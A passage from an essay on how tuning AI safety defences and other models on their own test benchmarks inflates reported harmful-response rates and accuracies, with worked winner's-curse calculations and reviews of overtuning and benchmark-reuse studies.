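The number of prompts also limits what the check could detect. Splitting DirectHarm's 400 prompts in this way leaves 80 for tuning and 320 for evaluation. At a rate of 8.8%, the 80 prompts would yield about seven harmful responses, with a standard error (the typical random error) of 3.2 percentage points. On the 320 prompts the standard error is 1.6 points, so a defence with a true rate of 8.8% could easily score anywhere from about 6% to 12%. RESTA's 11.9% is at the upper end of that range. The check could have exposed a defence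 whose true rate was 20%, but not a bias of one or two points.

Agreement between the held-out score and the main result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 320 held-out prompts make up four fifths of the 400 used for the main result. Suppose one configuration gave 10 harmful responses on the other 80 prompts (12.5%) and 25 on the 320 (7.8%). The rate over all 400 would be 8.75%, less than a point from the held-out rate, even though the rates on the two parts differ by almost five points.

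Djuhera and colleagues have a stronger argument than the check. They call SafeMERGE's hyperparameters structural, meaning that the right values depend on how far fine-tuning moves the layers and not on the quirks of particular prompts. Several facts favour this view for the threshold τ. It is compared with similarities computed from the weights alone. It is also too blunt to fix the response to one prompt, since it only moves whole layers in or out of the merge. The best values fell between 0.65 and 0.75 for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2, and a threshold that scored well on one model by luck would be unlikely to recur in two others. Djuhera and colleagues later reused their thresholds on three telecommunications tasks.

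However, all these models were tested on the same DirectHarm prompts. If those prompts are easier to defend against than other harmful requests, a threshold that is too low in general would look good for every model. Agreement between models makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one model's responses, but it is only weak evidence that the threshold would work on other prompts.

There is also no single right value of τ for a given model. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for Llama-2, while Djuhera and colleagues settled on 0.7 with the same similarity measure. The two groups fine-tuned on different data and modified the selected layers differently, so both values may be right for their own experiments. But a designer with a new task would still need harmful prompts to tune τ. The structural argument is also weaker for α, and it does not apply to the choice between four safe models.

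### Other ways in which test prompts shape a defence

A designer can use test prompts to choose a setting without comparing harmful-response rates. An early example is the perplexity filter tested against automated jailbreaks in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The attacks of the time added near-random characters and words to a request, which gave the whole prompt a very high perplexity. The filter blocked any prompt whose perplexity was above a threshold.

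Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench. They then tested the filter on harmful prompts with attack strings attached. It caught all the attacks on four of the five models and 99% on the other. It also let every plain AdvBench prompt through, which the choice of threshold guaranteed.

Reusing the prompts did little damage here. AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions, so the chance that a new prompt from the same source has higher perplexity than all of them is about 0.2%. The larger problem was that harmful requests are a poor guide to the perplexity of ordinary ones. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the filter wrongly blocked an average of 6.3%, and a version that checks short stretches of text one at a time blocked 8.9%. Jain and colleagues concluded that a filter that drops about one in ten ordinary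 requests would be untenable by itself.

The length of the stretch is another setting in that second version. Jain and colleagues used 10 tokens, which worked best on average when they compared several lengths on attacks designed to keep perplexity low. Choosing the length for that reason would be tuning on the test set in the ordinary sense, because the choice would depend on how many attacks the filter catches.

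Perplexity filters are now mostly of historical interest as a defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows why, reporting that such a filter works extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but not against readable attacks. The method of setting their threshold has lasted longer. *SafeAligner* (2024) includes a perplexity filter among the defences it compares, sets the threshold at the highest perplexity found in harmful queries, and cites an earlier paper for this practice. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which is not about harmful requests, sets the lowest threshold that filters out none of the original samples.

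The Gemini researchers instead chose an acceptable false-alarm rate and used a set of harmless emails to find the matching threshold for their filter. They used no attacks to set the threshold, so this choice does not bias the measured share of attacks that the filter catches.

The designer of a defence that edits a model must choose where to edit and how strongly. For edits to the weights, these choices include SafeLoRA's number of layers and RESTA's γ. Other methods add a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt, and the designer must pick a layer and a strength for the vector. With 32 layers and five candidate strengths, there are 160 configurations. An obvious way to choose among them is to plot the harmful-response rate of each on the test prompts.

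The wording of a safety prompt is harder to trace. Some defences, such as Self-Reminder, which *SafeAligner* also uses for comparison, add protective text before and after the user's request. A designer who sees the model fail on a benchmark prompt can rewrite a sentence and try again. The designer may not think of this as a hyperparameter search, and papers rarely include the rejected drafts. *HarmBench* adjusted its instructions to GPT-4 in much the same way, but for a judge rather than a defence.

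Researchers can avoid most of this problem by borrowing the wording of an instruction from earlier work. For a defence that paraphrases each request before it reaches the model, Jain and colleagues followed an earlier paper's procedure and used the plain instruction "paraphrase the following sentences". If they took that instruction unchanged from someone else, they could not have fitted it to their own test prompts.

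Finally, designers often train several versions of a model, or save checkpoints during training, and keep the safest. The closer the candidates are in true safety, the more this choice depends on luck, because it depends more on the particular prompts in the benchmark. When Djuhera and colleagues ran SafeInstruct on Llama-3.1 and GSM8K, the DirectHarm rate fell steadily from 17.8% to 14.4%, 13.7% and 12.5% as they added safety examples. They picked the version with the most examples, which anyone would have expected to be safest. Their safe models for Qwen-2 show no such trend, and checkpoints from a single training run can be even more alike.

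## Why the best of many test scores is too good

When several configurations of a defence work equally well, the one with the lowest harmful-response rate on a benchmark usually scored best because the prompts happened to suit it. On average, its measured rate is lower than its true rate, and the expected gap is the selection bias. A designer can estimate this gap from the number of prompts, the number of configurations and how similarly the configurations behave.

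Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this effect the winner's curse and cite a 1971 paper on competitive bidding. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the same thing happens whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option's true value is lower than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased.

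### The bias when all configurations are equally good

A measured harmful-response rate is the true rate plus a random error. For a true rate p and n randomly drawn prompts, the standard error is

s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses the same binomial model for a language model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. If the true rate of harmful responses is 9%, a defended model gives 36 of them on average over 400 prompts, and s is 1.43 percentage points.

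Now suppose a designer tries 20 configurations, each with a true rate of 9%. Some will give 30 harmful responses and others 42. The designer reports the lowest score, which is 9% plus the lowest of the 20 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that this score is 9% or higher is a few in a million, because all 20 configurations would need to have average or bad luck at once.

How far the lowest score falls below 9% depends on the number of configurations, K. Let m(K) be the average of the highest value among K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution is symmetric, so the lowest value averages −m(K). For 20 draws m(K) is 1.87, and the best score averages about

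9% − 1.43 × 1.87 = 6.3%

The designer would report a rate almost a third below the true one, although the search improved nothing.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because all the configurations face the same prompts. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy prompts, every score will be too low. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. Each error then has a shared part with variance rs² and a separate part with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part moves all the scores together, so it has no influence on which configuration wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the separate parts produce selection bias, and their standard deviation is s√(1 − r). This gives the general formula:

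selection bias ≈ s × √(1 − r) × m(K)

With a correlation of 0.8, the bias in the example is 1.43 × 0.447 × 1.87 = 1.2 points, so the best score averages 7.8%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the errors the same way for language models that rewrite their own instructions. Its equation reduces to this one when all the candidates are equally good.

The next table applies the formula to searches of different sizes, again with 400 prompts and a true rate of 9% for every configuration.

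| Configurations tried | m(K) | Average best score, independent errors | Average best score, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.4% | 7.4% |

The first few configurations add most of the bias. With independent errors, going from one configuration to ten adds 2.2 points, and the next 90 add only another 1.4. The common approximation m(K) ≈ √(2 ln K) is accurate only for very large searches. Hu and Tang point out that for four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03.

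The worst score is misleading too. Xu and colleagues show that selection distorts the whole ranking, so among equally good candidates, scores near the top are too high and those near the bottom are too low. In the example with independent errors, the 20 scores would typically range from about 6.3% to 11.7%. A designer who plotted them against a threshold could easily conclude that the threshold matters a lot, when it has no effect.

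### What makes the bias smaller

Test-tuning often does less harm than the independent case suggests, mainly because different configurations make correlated errors. If two configurations each give 36 harmful responses on 400 prompts, they would both fail on only about 3 prompts if their failures were independent, but on about 29 at a correlation of 0.8. A large overlap is more plausible, especially for neighbouring values of the same threshold, because some prompts are much harder to defend against than others. Some neighbouring values, such as two close SafeMERGE thresholds, can even produce the same model and should then count as one configuration.

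Different wordings of an instruction have less in common. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the candidates shared between 40% and 56% of the error variance in their measured gains, which makes the bias a quarter to a third smaller than it would be with independent errors. Sampling responses at random also lowers the correlation, because even the same model then fails on somewhat different prompts in each run.

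Correlation reduces the selection bias but not the ordinary random error. At a correlation of 0.8, the shared part of the error still has a standard deviation of 1.28 points. All 20 configurations may look safer than they are because the benchmark's prompts are easy, and comparing the configurations with each other won't reveal this error.

The bias also shrinks when one configuration is clearly better than the rest, since it will usually score highest even without luck. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced. The table below converts their results to a benchmark with 400 prompts, assuming a standard error of 1.43 points for every configuration.

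| Gap between neighbouring true rates | Average bias of the best score | Chance of choosing the best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 points | All are equally good |
| 1.4 points | 0.8 points | 73% |
| 2.9 points | 0.3 points | 92% |
| 4.3 points | 0.1 points | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding an error in their simulation. The original 2006 paper understated the bias, giving 0.22 standard errors instead of 0.54 at a gap of one standard error. A moderate lead therefore offers less protection than readers of that paper would think. But if the errors are correlated, the gap only needs to be large relative to the parts of the errors that are not shared. With a correlation of 0.8, each of these parts has a standard deviation of 0.64 points.

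The winner's bias can be smaller when one model is clearly ahead, as two public leaderboards show. Xu and colleagues estimated this bias on two sets of customer-service tasks, each with 114 tasks and seven models. The estimated bias was 2.2 points in the retail set, where five models were too close to separate, but only 0.2 points in the telecom set, where one model was clearly ahead. Part of this difference arises because the telecom leader scored 98%, and a score that close to 100% has less random error.

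Halving the bias takes about four times as many prompts, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of prompts. Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. The next table shows how the number of prompts affects the best of 20 configurations with independent errors and a true rate of 9%. The exact averages come from the binomial distribution, which accounts for the number of harmful responses being whole and never negative.

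| Prompts | Standard error | Average best score, by the formula | Average best score, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.5 points | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 400 | 1.4 points | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 1,600 | 0.7 points | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The formula works well for 400 prompts or more. It exaggerates the bias on small sets, but the exact bias there is still large. With 40 prompts, the best of 20 configurations would produce no harmful responses in 37% of searches, even though each configuration has a true failure rate of one prompt in eleven.

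The bias also becomes larger relative to the true rate as defences improve. At a true rate of 3% and 400 prompts, the best of 20 independent configurations would average about 1.5%, half the true rate. At a true rate of 9%, the best score would average less than a third below it.

### What makes the bias larger

The number of configurations in the formula should include everything the designer tried and could have reported, even abandoned versions. Training each of the 20 configurations with five random seeds and keeping the best model gives 100 candidates. With a correlation of 0.8, the average best score drops from 7.8% to 7.4%.

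Choosing among judges inflates the result more than the formula suggests. Some judges are more lenient than others on every prompt, so a designer who tries three and reports the lowest rate will tend to pick the most lenient one. This part of the error does not shrink as the benchmark grows, unlike the part that comes from luck with the prompts.

One defence may also be tuned more than another. If a designer tries 100 configurations of their own defence and five of a rival's, theirs will look about 0.9 points better when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, even if the two are equally safe. With independent errors, the gap would be 1.9 points.

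The formula also assumes that the designer listed the configurations before seeing any scores. A designer who rewrites a safety instruction after reading the 36 harmful responses breaks that assumption. The new version is tailored to the prompts that produced them, so its score can improve much more than its true rate.

Keeping only changes that improve the score can mislead a designer even if they test one change at a time. Suppose the measured difference between the old and new versions has a standard error of 0.9 points, as it would with 400 prompts and a correlation of 0.8. A change that makes the defence worse by 0.9 points will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured improvement averages roughly half a point, and the error averages 1.53 standard errors by Hu and Tang's calculation.

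Hu and Tang also measured how this luck builds up over many rounds. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The tasks were mathematics and text classification, not safety. With 16 questions, the measured gains of versions accepted in the first round were 9.1 points too high on average. After 11 to 20 rounds, the current version's score was 13.6 points too high, allowing for the error in the starting instruction's score. With 256 questions, the figures were 0.1 and 1.7 points.

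However, the luck did not simply add up from one round to the next, because once a version had a lucky score, new versions needed a higher score to replace it. With 16 questions, replacements for an already selected version overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points predicted for a fresh set of questions. Reusing the same questions therefore made the loop somewhat less likely to replace a version, though it may also have kept versions in place that were chosen by luck.

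Automatic search methods can also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as Bayesian optimisation does. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) describes a comparison of Bayesian optimisation with random search on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation had a larger gap between the score used for tuning and the score on new data, but the configurations it found did slightly better on new data. A search method can therefore produce a more biased score and still lead to a better final choice.

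### Scores of zero

A score of zero is especially easy to misread after a search. At a true rate of 3%, a single configuration has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of giving no harmful responses to 100 prompts. Among 20 such configurations with independent errors, the chance that at least one gives none is

1 − (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)²⁰ = 62%

A designer who searches this way and reports the best result will probably publish a perfect score for a defence that fails on 3 requests in 100.

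When a defence shows no failures on n prompts, researchers often use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit for the true failure rate at about 3 ÷ n, or 3% for 100 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule rarely understates the risk when researchers apply it to one configuration fixed in advance, because a defence with a true failure rate above 3% would show no failures on 100 prompts less than 5% of the time.

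After a search, the relevant probability is the chance that at least one configuration would show no failures, rather than that 5%. For 20 independent configurations with true rates of 3%, this chance is 62%. It falls to 5% when the true rates are 5.8%. The upper limit after a search among 20 configurations is therefore close to 6 ÷ n, twice the usual value. For 100 configurations it is about 7.6 ÷ n.

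Correlation between the configurations' errors also makes a perfect score much less likely. Suppose that 2.4% of prompts defeat all 20 configurations, and that each configuration also fails independently on 0.6% of the others. Every configuration still has a true failure rate of 3%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. At least one configuration can get a perfect score only if the benchmark contains none of the prompts that defeat them all, so the chance drops from 62% to about 9%. That is still nearly twice the 5% used in the rule of three.

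A perfect score is also weaker evidence when it is the best of many. Kaur calculates that, in one fixed evaluation, 457 prompts are enough for a perfect score to shift the odds by a factor of ten in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. If the score is the best from 20 independent configurations, all with the same true rate, the factor falls to just under five. A large search is more likely to produce a perfect score under either harm rate, so the score does less to distinguish them.

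### An optimistic score and a worse configuration

Choosing by a noisy score can lead a designer to publish a rate that is too good, to choose a worse configuration than another they had already tried, or both. Schneider and colleagues call the first harm meta-overfitting and define it as the true error of the chosen configuration minus its score in the search. They call the second overtuning and define it as the true error of the chosen configuration minus the lowest true error among all configurations that led the search at some point.

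For example, suppose a designer tries three thresholds in turn. Their measured harmful-response rates are 12%, 9% and 8%, and their true rates are 11%, 9% and 10%. The designer adopts each threshold in turn because its measured rate is the lowest so far, and ends up with the third. The meta-overfitting is 10% − 8% = 2 points, the gap between the third threshold's true and measured rates. The overtuning is 10% − 9% = 1 point, because the second threshold had a lower true rate.

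If all 20 configurations have a true rate of 9%, the reported score will be too good but the choice cannot be wrong. Real configurations usually differ. Suppose that their true rates have an average of 9% and a standard deviation of 1 point, again with 400 prompts. Hu and Tang's equations for normally distributed rates and errors then give these averages for a search among 20:

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.8 |
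|---|---|---|
| Reported rate of the chosen configuration | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| True rate of the chosen configuration | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| True rate of the safest configuration | 7.1% | 7.1% |

If the errors are independent, the search is still worth doing because it lowers the true rate from 9% to 7.9%. But the designer reports 5.7%, so only about a third of the apparent improvement is real. The designer also misses a configuration that is 0.8 points safer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, about 70% of the apparent improvement is real.

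Tuning on separate validation prompts keeps the choice of configuration from making the test score too optimistic, but the designer may still choose a worse configuration. If the designer chose among the same configurations on 400 validation prompts, the true rate of the chosen one would still average 7.9%, and its test score would now average 7.9% too. A small validation split makes the choice worse on average, and with 80 validation prompts and independent errors, the true rate would average 8.4%.

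*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which configuration looked best on the examples used for the search from the question of how well a configuration would do on new data, on average, if someone repeated the whole search and used whatever it returned. In the table's independent case, the answer to the second question is 7.9%. A reader who wants to apply the same tuning procedure to their own model needs that number, not the 5.7%.

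Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated both harms with standard classifiers. To show that a search can make the choice worse, they generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known source, so they could calculate the true error at every step of the search. An automatic search kept lowering the error estimated from each dataset. The true error also fell for about 30 to 40 steps, then began to rise as the search adjusted the settings to chance patterns in the sample.

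They saw the same problem on real data when they compared a simple classifier, which had two hyperparameters, with a more flexible version that had a separate scaling factor for every input. The flexible version could use any setting of the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could never have been worse. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version scored better in tuning but misclassified 22.8% of new cases, against 16.7% for the simple one. The simple classifier was significantly better on most of the 13 datasets.

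Large mistakes of this kind seem to be uncommon. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven collections of tuning experiments and found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In about 10%, the chosen configuration did worse on new data than the first or default one. These shares exclude runs in which tuning could barely improve the result, and they vary widely between collections.

Cawley and Talbot examined how tuning can produce an optimistic score by comparing two ways of combining it with cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on nine tenths of the data and test on the remaining tenth. In the sound version, they retuned the classifier each time without the tenth used for testing, whereas in the biased version they tuned it once beforehand on all the data. The biased version gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, even though they tuned only two hyperparameters.

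The difference was often small, but many published differences are small too. On a breast-cancer dataset, the biased method gave an error of 26.3% and the sound method gave 27.5%. When Cawley and Talbot tested three classifiers on the same dataset with proper tuning, the error rates were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other, so tuning on the test data could easily have determined which classifier looked best.

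Applying the same biased procedure to every method does not make the comparison fair, because some methods benefit more than others. Cawley and Talbot showed this with a widely used shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five random splits of a dataset and use the median settings for all the splits. On the heart-disease data, this lowered the reported error of one classifier by 1.0 points and of another by 0.3. This happened partly because test examples were reused. But the shortcut still made results look too good when no test examples had been used for tuning, because the median of five searches is more reliable than the single search that a user would run. The methods that were hardest to tune reliably therefore gained the largest unfair advantage.

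## How much test-set tuning inflates scores and changes rankings

The size of the selection bias depends on how similar the configurations are, which a designer rarely knows in advance. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues measured the bias by comparing tuning on the test set with tuning on a validation set, using the same 36,000 trained models. The average inflation ranged from about 0.1 percentage points on a large test set to nearly 3 points on a small one. Tuning on the test set hardly changed the models' ranking, provided all of them were tuned the same way.

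### The Delft experiment

The experiment covers five classification benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs, and MNIST-1D of synthetic data derived from images of digits. The other three are language tasks. In RTE a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Fregonara and colleagues tested eight network architectures on each benchmark, ranging in size from about 1,300 weights to 142 million.

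For every architecture they repeated the same procedure 30 times:

1. Draw a training set at random from the pool of examples, and divide the leftover examples equally between a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 configurations at random. On CIFAR-10, each one fixed the learning rate, two other settings of the training algorithm, the number of training steps and the random seed for the starting weights.
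3. Train one model with each configuration and measure its accuracy on both sets.
4. Choose one model by validation-tuning and one by test-tuning, and calculate how much higher the second one scores on the test set.

That makes 8 × 30 × 30 = 7,200 models per benchmark. Both rules applied to the same 30 trained models, so the gap in step 4 can only come from the examples used to choose among them.

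The average gap also directly measures selection bias. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, so tuning on either should, on average, pick equally good models. Any average advantage in the test-tuned score is therefore luck. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images, the validation-tuned choices averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, which supports the conclusion that test-tuning raised the reported score without finding better models.

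| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Gap for the eight architectures | Average gap | Runs with no gap | Changes in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.12 points | 48% | None |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 0.6 points | 20% | One pair of neighbours |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.3 points | 13% | One pair of neighbours |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.1 points | 41% | None |
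| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 1.8 points | 26% | None |

In the runs with no gap, both rules had nearly always picked the same configuration, not two that happened to score the same.

Fregonara and colleagues attribute the lower share of ties on the language tasks to small test sets and noisy training. Test-set size cannot be the whole explanation, because MNIST-1D and MRPC have test sets of almost equal size but shares of ties of 41% and 13%. The search range probably matters too. On MNIST-1D the learning rates spanned a factor of 1,000, so many of the 30 configurations were probably poor and a clear winner was easy to find. On the language tasks they spanned a factor of 20 around values that earlier papers had recommended. A designer who tries only sensible thresholds for a defence should likewise expect fewer ties.

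The gap was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. It became significant after about three configurations on four benchmarks, and after about 13 on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence of a serious problem than it sounds, because the test-tuned score can never be the lower of the two. Significance is measured as the share of runs with a gap plus half the share without one, so the measure is 50% when no run has a gap and higher otherwise. A gap of any size in four of 30 runs is enough to count as significant.

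To see whether a larger search would change the result, they reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations per run. The two rules tied in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 before. But the rerun also used a larger test set, with 10,000 examples instead of about 736, which reduces the effect of chance on scores. It therefore cannot show how searching 100 configurations would affect results on a small test set.

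### Inflation compared with run-to-run noise

Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild because it is mostly smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, which they measure as the standard deviation of the validation-tuned accuracy over the 30 runs. The average gap was smaller than this standard deviation in 35 of the 40 combinations. It was about half the standard deviation on the two image benchmarks and 0.7 to 1.0 times as large on the language tasks.

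This comparison understates the importance of the inflation, because noise raises some scores and lowers others, while test-tuning never lowers one. Most of the noise in this experiment also seems to come from drawing a new test set for every run. For the best MNIST-1D network, random sampling of 736 test examples would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.76 points, the same as across the 30 runs. For the best models on MRPC and CIFAR-10, sampling would produce standard deviations of 1.26 and 0.20 points, compared with 1.33 and 0.21 across the runs.

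Methods on a published benchmark are scored on the same test examples, so comparing two scores cancels much of the noise. It cancels the inflation from test-set tuning only if both methods had similar tuning.

The close match between noise and sampling error also makes the results easier to apply elsewhere, because the gap can be measured in standard errors of the test score. The average gap is between about 0.5 and 1 standard errors on all five benchmarks, although in points it is 15 times as large on RTE as on CIFAR-10. Thirty independent and equally good configurations would have produced a gap of about two standard errors. The gaps here were half to three quarters smaller than that because configurations were similar to one another and some were clearly better than the rest.

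### One test-tuned model against a validation-tuned rival

Fregonara and colleagues think researchers should be free to tune on the test set as long as they disclose it. They point out that the practice is already common, partly because some benchmark makers withhold the official test labels. The published procedure for RoBERTa, a well-known language model, keeps the version with the best validation accuracy and reports its result on those same examples. Textbooks condemn such tuning, which gives researchers a reason to keep quiet about it. They argue that open reporting does more good than prohibition if the inflation is small and the leaderboard has the same winner either way.

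Their rankings support this argument when everyone tunes in the same way. The eight architectures ranked in the same order under both rules on three benchmarks, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. Those pairs were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart to begin with. The top-ranked model did not change on any benchmark.

Test-tuning helped some models more than others, though. On RTE, it added 1.3 points to the best model's score and 2.8 to the worst model's. The ranking didn't change because the worst model was 5.9 points behind the next one. An extra gain of 1.5 points could easily have changed the order of two closer models.

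A bigger problem arises when a researcher tunes one model on the test set and its rival on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the test-tuned model, but they do not work out how often it would reverse a ranking. Their published averages make that easy to calculate. For each pair of neighbours in the validation-tuned ranking, the lower model gets its test-tuned score and the higher one keeps its validation-tuned score. These are the results for MRPC:

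| Model | Validation-tuned accuracy | Test-tuned accuracy | Does its test-tuned score beat the validation-tuned score of the model above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-small | 86.23% | 87.22% | (top model) |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.96% | 87.13% | Yes |
| XLNet-base | 84.78% | 85.83% | No |
| ALBERT-base | 84.30% | 85.65% | Yes |
| MobileBERT | 82.84% | 84.09% | No |
| ELECTRA-small | 82.54% | 84.12% | Yes |
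| BERT-base | 82.30% | 83.77% | Yes |
| DistilBERT | 81.33% | 82.71% | Yes |

The lower model overtakes the higher one in five of the seven pairs. The same calculation gives five of seven on RTE, four on CoLA, three on MNIST-1D and one on CIFAR-10, or 18 of 35 altogether. On MNIST-1D, even the third-placed network would beat the first, by 64.75% to 64.59%. On three of the five benchmarks, tuning only the runner-up on the test set would change the winner.

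These scores are averages over 30 runs, more than most papers can do. Suppose a paper compares one run of RoBERTa with one run of DeBERTa on MRPC, each on its own random split, with the noise measured in the experiment. If both are tuned on the validation set, RoBERTa scores higher about 44% of the time, although it is slightly worse on average. If RoBERTa is instead tuned on the test set, that rises to about 68%. A shared test set would reduce the noise, so the unfair tuning would decide the result even more often.

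Safety papers can easily make an unequal comparison by tuning a new defence on the benchmark and leaving its rivals at their published settings, which Djuhera and colleagues took care to avoid. Disclosing the tuning doesn't fix the comparison, because readers still don't know how much it inflated the new defence's score. The argument for openly tuning on the test set is therefore convincing only when the rivals were tuned the same way.

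### Searches that end with a worse configuration

The Delft gaps show how much tuning on the test set inflates a score. Schneider and colleagues instead measured overtuning, so their main percentages show how often a search ended with a worse configuration than one it had already found, not how much its score was inflated.

To compare searches on different tasks, they express the loss as a share of what the search could have gained:

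relative overtuning = (true error of the final choice − lowest true error of any leader) ÷ (true error of the first configuration − lowest true error of any leader)

A "leader" is any configuration that had the best score at some point in the search. For the three thresholds in the earlier example, with true harmful-response rates of 11%, 9% and 10%, the result is (10 − 9) ÷ (11 − 9) = 0.5, so the search lost half of its possible gain. A result above 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe, means the designer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

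About 60% of runs had no overtuning, another 10% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain, and about 10% had severe overtuning. Results varied widely across the seven collections of experiments. One collection, which tuned small networks on four regression datasets, had almost no overtuning. In two others, more than half of the runs had some overtuning, and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

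These shares leave out runs in which the best leader improved on the first configuration by less than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, because the denominator would be close to zero. About 38.5% of all runs fell below this limit, including every run in which the first configuration was truly the best of the leaders and the search could only do nothing or make things worse. The severe cases among the remaining runs amount to about 6% of all runs, but the omitted runs may include more harmful searches.

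Overtuning was more common on smaller datasets. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to one of the collections, which has 14,400 runs, each with 500 random configurations, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. In this model, the odds of overtuning were about a quarter lower with 1,000 examples than with 500, and almost half as high with 5,000. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

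They also modelled how much tuning inflated scores in this collection. For a simple classifier tuned for accuracy, the model's coefficients imply that the winning score was about 3.0 points too high with 100 validation examples and about 0.5 points too high with 1,000. For CatBoost, a more flexible method, the inflation was 5.1 points with 100 examples. These estimates are rough because the model assumes that the effects of dataset size and method add up. They are still a useful warning about small benchmarks, since 100 examples is a common size for a set of harmful prompts.

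### What years of reuse did to public benchmarks

Before the Delft experiment, the best evidence came from benchmarks that a whole field had reused for years. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that such reuse appears to invalidate the usual statistical guarantees.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) was the first large check. It tested a wide range of models on new images collected to be as similar to the originals as possible. The models lost between 4 and 10 points of accuracy, which seemed to confirm that tuning on the test set inflates scores. However, newer models lost less than older ones, although their designers had had more opportunity to adapt to the original images.

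Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) extended their work to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedure for gathering and labelling images to build new test sets, then tested models spanning a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They considered three possible causes: adaptation to the old test images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and random error. Random error could not explain the ImageNet drop, because with 10,000 new images it would rarely exceed one point.

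To separate adaptation from difficulty, they compared many models. If recent progress had come from adapting to the old images, it should have largely disappeared on the new ones. Instead, the accuracies followed two straight lines:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Model rankings barely changed between the old and new test images, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%.

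Small decisions about which images to include had a large effect on measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of human annotators who matched each candidate image to its class. On the set that best reproduced the shares for the original ImageNet images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images. On a set of only the images that annotators had chosen most often, it was 2.1 points higher. Both sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

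Their method could not rule out that every model's score was inflated equally, because equal inflation would not change the slope or the rankings. The Delft experiment found a nearly uniform shift, but on CIFAR-10 it averaged only 0.12 points. Inflation of that size from one search could explain very little of a drop of 3 to 15 points. A decade of searches by many groups might add up to more, but Fregonara and colleagues say they did not measure this.

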